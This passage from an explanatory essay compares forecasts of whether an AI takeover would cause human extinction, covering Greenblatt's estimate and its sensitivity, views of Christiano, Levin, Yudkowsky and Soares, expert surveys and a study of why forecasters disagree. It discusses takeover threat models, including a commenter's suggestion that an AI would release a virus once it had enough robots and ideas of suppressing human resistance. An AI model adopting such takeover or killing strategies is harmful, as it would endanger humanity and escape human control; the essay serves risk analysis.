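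### Which guess matters most

The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. It is based on the assumption that industrial expansion kills everyone if the AIs have no motive to prevent this, and that at least some people survive if they have one.

| Change to Greenblatt's inputs | Chance of extinction after a takeover |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| AIs never actively want to kill people | 19% |
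| The takeover itself is twice as likely to kill everyone (10%) | 27% |
| The takeover itself kills everyone half the time | 59% |
| A small motive to spare people is 50% likely, not 85% | 54% |
| A small motive to spare people is 15% likely | 86% |
| A small motive to spare people is 10% likely | 91% |

The bottom two rows match the view of a commenter on the notes, who put the chance that the AIs would care even "a little bit" at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The commenter gave about 1 percent to concern that comes from training, 1 percent to trade with branches of reality where humanity succeeded, and 5 to 10 percent to present or future trade with aliens. The commenter thought that training that gave an AI real concern for people would probably have gone well enough to prevent the takeover. This is a good argument about the AIs' own preferences, since a takeover is evidence that training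 went badly. It is weaker against rewards from outsiders, which don't depend on how well the training went.

Greenblatt also became less optimistic. In the discussion below his Redwood Research notes, he put the chance that AIs care enough on their own to give up a ten-billionth of their resources at about 35 percent, and the chance that trade would give them a reason to do so at about 75 percent, provided that they care about such trades and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or about 84 percent, which is almost his original figure. But he agrees that they are correlated, because both depend on how common kindness is among powerful minds. In the extreme case where every AI that cared also had a reason to trade, the combined chance would be only 75 percent.

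He then raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to 35 percent, and the chance that it causes something close to extinction to 25 percent. With his other inputs unchanged, the total chance of extinction is about 32 percent. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

Commenters also challenged Greenblatt's 5 percent for the takeover itself. He chose a low figure partly because human coups usually kill a small share of the population. He also thinks AIs could often build up power gradually, in which case mass killing would mainly provoke resistance. One commenter answered that coup leaders want people to rule over, while an AI might not. Another thought that an AI only slightly stronger than humanity would do best to release a virus as soon as it had enough robots. The 5 percent seems to be the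 weakest part of Greenblatt's estimate, since he doubts that an AI's slight concern for people would protect them during a takeover.

### Other forecasts

Christiano's figures are about mass death, not extinction. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he wrote that there was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" that a takeover would kill billions. He had trouble making such numbers clear. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reported that he had said on a podcast that there was a 10 to 20% chance of a takeover that ends with many or most people dead, and perhaps a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level.

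Christiano later published a longer list of estimates to prevent confusion. He gave a 22 percent chance of a takeover and an 11 percent chance of a takeover that kills more than half of humanity, which again implies a 50 percent chance of mass death given a takeover. He gave a further 9 percent chance that most people die for other reasons around the same time, such as a more destructive war. His figure closest to "50/50" was a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Most people survive in more than half of those cases.

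John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, expects either few deaths or nearly total ones. His figures are not conditional on takeover:

- a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 percent of people
- an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent
- a 29 percent chance that it kills everyone or keeps a tiny remnant in something like a zoo.

He expects about 89 percent of people to die if an AI takes over. Together, these numbers imply that he thinks a takeover is roughly 35 percent likely.

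Levin compares the possible outcomes to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle produce a crash that about half the passengers survive. He also expects people to resist desperately if, for example, the oceans were about to boil, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. A society's defences can hold for a long time and then fail suddenly, as when a pandemic overwhelms the hospitals.

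The argument from resistance is persuasive if people can still hurt the AI. It is less persuasive if the AI can assign a guard to every person, because it could then stop the resistance without killing the resisters. Levin also puts extinction and the survival of a tiny remnant in the same category, while Greenblatt wouldn't count the second as extinction, so some of their disagreement is about definitions.

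Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Their estimate isn't conditional on a takeover, which they also think is nearly certain. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critical response to their book, puts Yudkowsky's probability of takeover at more than 98 percent and argues that his reasoning doesn't support that figure. Soares leaves some room for survivors after a takeover. He said he wasn't arguing with high confidence against humanity having a small future in an alien zoo, or on an asteroid turned into a computer.

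The table puts these views on a common scale, filling some gaps by calculation from the forecasters' other numbers.

| Forecaster | Outcome | Chance given a takeover | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Extinction | 25%, later about 32% | Not given |
| Commenter on Greenblatt's notes | Extinction | 86–91%, with Greenblatt's other inputs | Not given |
| Christiano | More than half of people die | 50% | 11% |
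| Levin | Everyone dies, or all but a tiny remnant | Roughly 80–90% | 29% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Extinction | Nearly certain | Nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence |

### What surveys have asked

Surveys cover many more people, but the ones described here had no question about how likely extinction would be after a takeover. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. In it, a panel of AI experts, skilled general forecasters and members of the public estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

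| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. A catastrophe on this scale would kill more than 800 million people, but it could leave over seven billion alive and need not involve a takeover. To be consistent, the median expert could therefore give sudden extinction from AI this century a probability of at most 10 percent, and their actual estimate could be far lower.

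Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes an open-ended survey of researchers' worries. The team coded thousands of responses by hand and found that extinction was not a leading concern. This shows what researchers think about most, not how likely they think extinction is. A researcher could give extinction a 5 percent chance and still write about misinformation because it is already happening.

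The best-known figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey ran in autumn 2023. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of those who answered put the chance of AI causing human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 5 percent or more. The question combines extinction with loss of control, so a respondent certain that AIs would take over but spare everyone could have answered 100 percent.

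Combining extinction with other bad outcomes in one question can change the answer a lot. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 20 percent chance that the first AIs people could no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30 percent chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as a partly misaligned AI or a dictator with an obedient one. That 30 percent applies to the remaining 80 percent, which adds 24 percentage points, so his answer to a combined question might be more than twice his answer about extinction. People also disagree about which outcomes count as "doom". In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, from December 2025, about 80 percent of the 21 people who answered didn't count disempowerment.

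Small changes in wording also affect the answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that Grace has led the survey four times since 2016. In the 2022 round, the median answer was 5 percent for AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment, but 10 percent for the same outcome happening because people couldn't control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people may have answered the two questions, but the gap suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled probability in mind.

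### Where optimists and pessimists part ways

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disagreements in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break each guest's argument about AI into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions, 106 pessimistic ones, and more than 7,500 contradictory pairs. They counted a disagreement as a root if it didn't depend on another.

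| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 40% | 29% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 11% |
| Present facts | 19% | 39% |
| Values | 11% | 17% |

Pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Their second most common argument was that technology is outpacing oversight. Optimists argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon, or that AI lacks the drives that would make it harmful because it is designed rather than evolved.

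The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and expects many good AIs to contain the bad ones, much as spam filters block spam. Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, thinks AIs will keep modifying themselves and that people won't get a second chance after a fatal mistake. Both agree that extinction would be unacceptable.

Nearly all of this is about whether AIs will take over, not whether they would then kill everyone. LeCun's good AIs, for example, are meant to prevent a takeover. We can therefore learn little from the study about the dispute between Greenblatt and his critics, who mostly take the takeover for granted and disagree about what the AIs would want afterwards. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and the models had to infer about a third of the causal premises that the study used, because the speakers never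 stated them. But the disagreement over Greenblatt's estimate seems to fit the same pattern, since it is mainly about what training does to an AI's preferences and nobody involved thinks human extinction would be fine.

### What the numbers are worth

No AI takeover has happened, so no forecaster has a track record of predicting what follows one. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected estimates of "p(doom)", the chance of an AI catastrophe. They ranged from Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent to LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent, said that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

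Experts' estimates also change without much new evidence. In the 2023 discussion of Soares's post, Greenblatt gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. Together these put the chance of extinction at about 33 percent. He later lowered the first figure from 50 percent to 33 and then to 20, which would put extinction below 20 percent. He put the chance of extinction at 25 percent in his Redwood Research notes, and his further revisions imply about 32 percent. Christiano says he might answer 33 percent one day and 66 percent the next, and asks readers to treat his figures as having half a significant digit.

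The forecasts also aren't independent. Greenblatt, Christiano, Soares and Shulman argued with one another in the same discussions, and Levin was answering Greenblatt. If several of them agree, they may have found the same argument convincing, and they could all be wrong for the same reason. AI researchers who answer surveys are a broader group, but skill at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting what it would do with absolute power.

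Putting a number on the question seems worthwhile, although one commenter on Greenblatt's notes wondered whether we know too little to do so. Greenblatt's breakdown is useful because a critic can identify which step is wrong and see how much it changes the estimate. His final figure of 25 percent is much less informative than the finding that it could be 90 percent if he is wrong about AIs caring slightly about humans.

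### Should the exact figure matter?

Greenblatt thinks the likelihood of extinction after a takeover shouldn't change what most people do. Whether it is 10 percent or 90 percent, humanity would lose control of its future, and many people would probably die. Christiano likewise says a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable. He estimated that a takeover is 22 percent likely. On that estimate, a 25 percent chance of extinction afterwards makes the overall chance about 5.5 percent, and a 90 percent chance makes it about 20 percent, both of which would be extraordinary risks to accept.

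Shulman objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He argued that telling people a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, if this is false, would be deceptive and could frighten them into supporting a cause they might otherwise rank lower. He compared it to climate activists claiming that missing the next emissions target would soon kill everyone.

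Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He does expect people to die, and thinks remote possibilities such as aliens reviving us shouldn't stop him from warning of a lethal danger. He compared this to people who believe in an afterlife but still warn their friends about cliffs. He also doubted that people would, on reflection, care mainly about their own lives and families.

Greenblatt and Christiano seem right that the exact figure matters little to the case for preventing a takeover. But Shulman is right that people deserve an honest answer about whether they would die, including how uncertain that answer is. The figure also matters for choices that wouldn't prevent a takeover but could affect how many people survive one, such as whether to work on giving AIs a slight concern for people.
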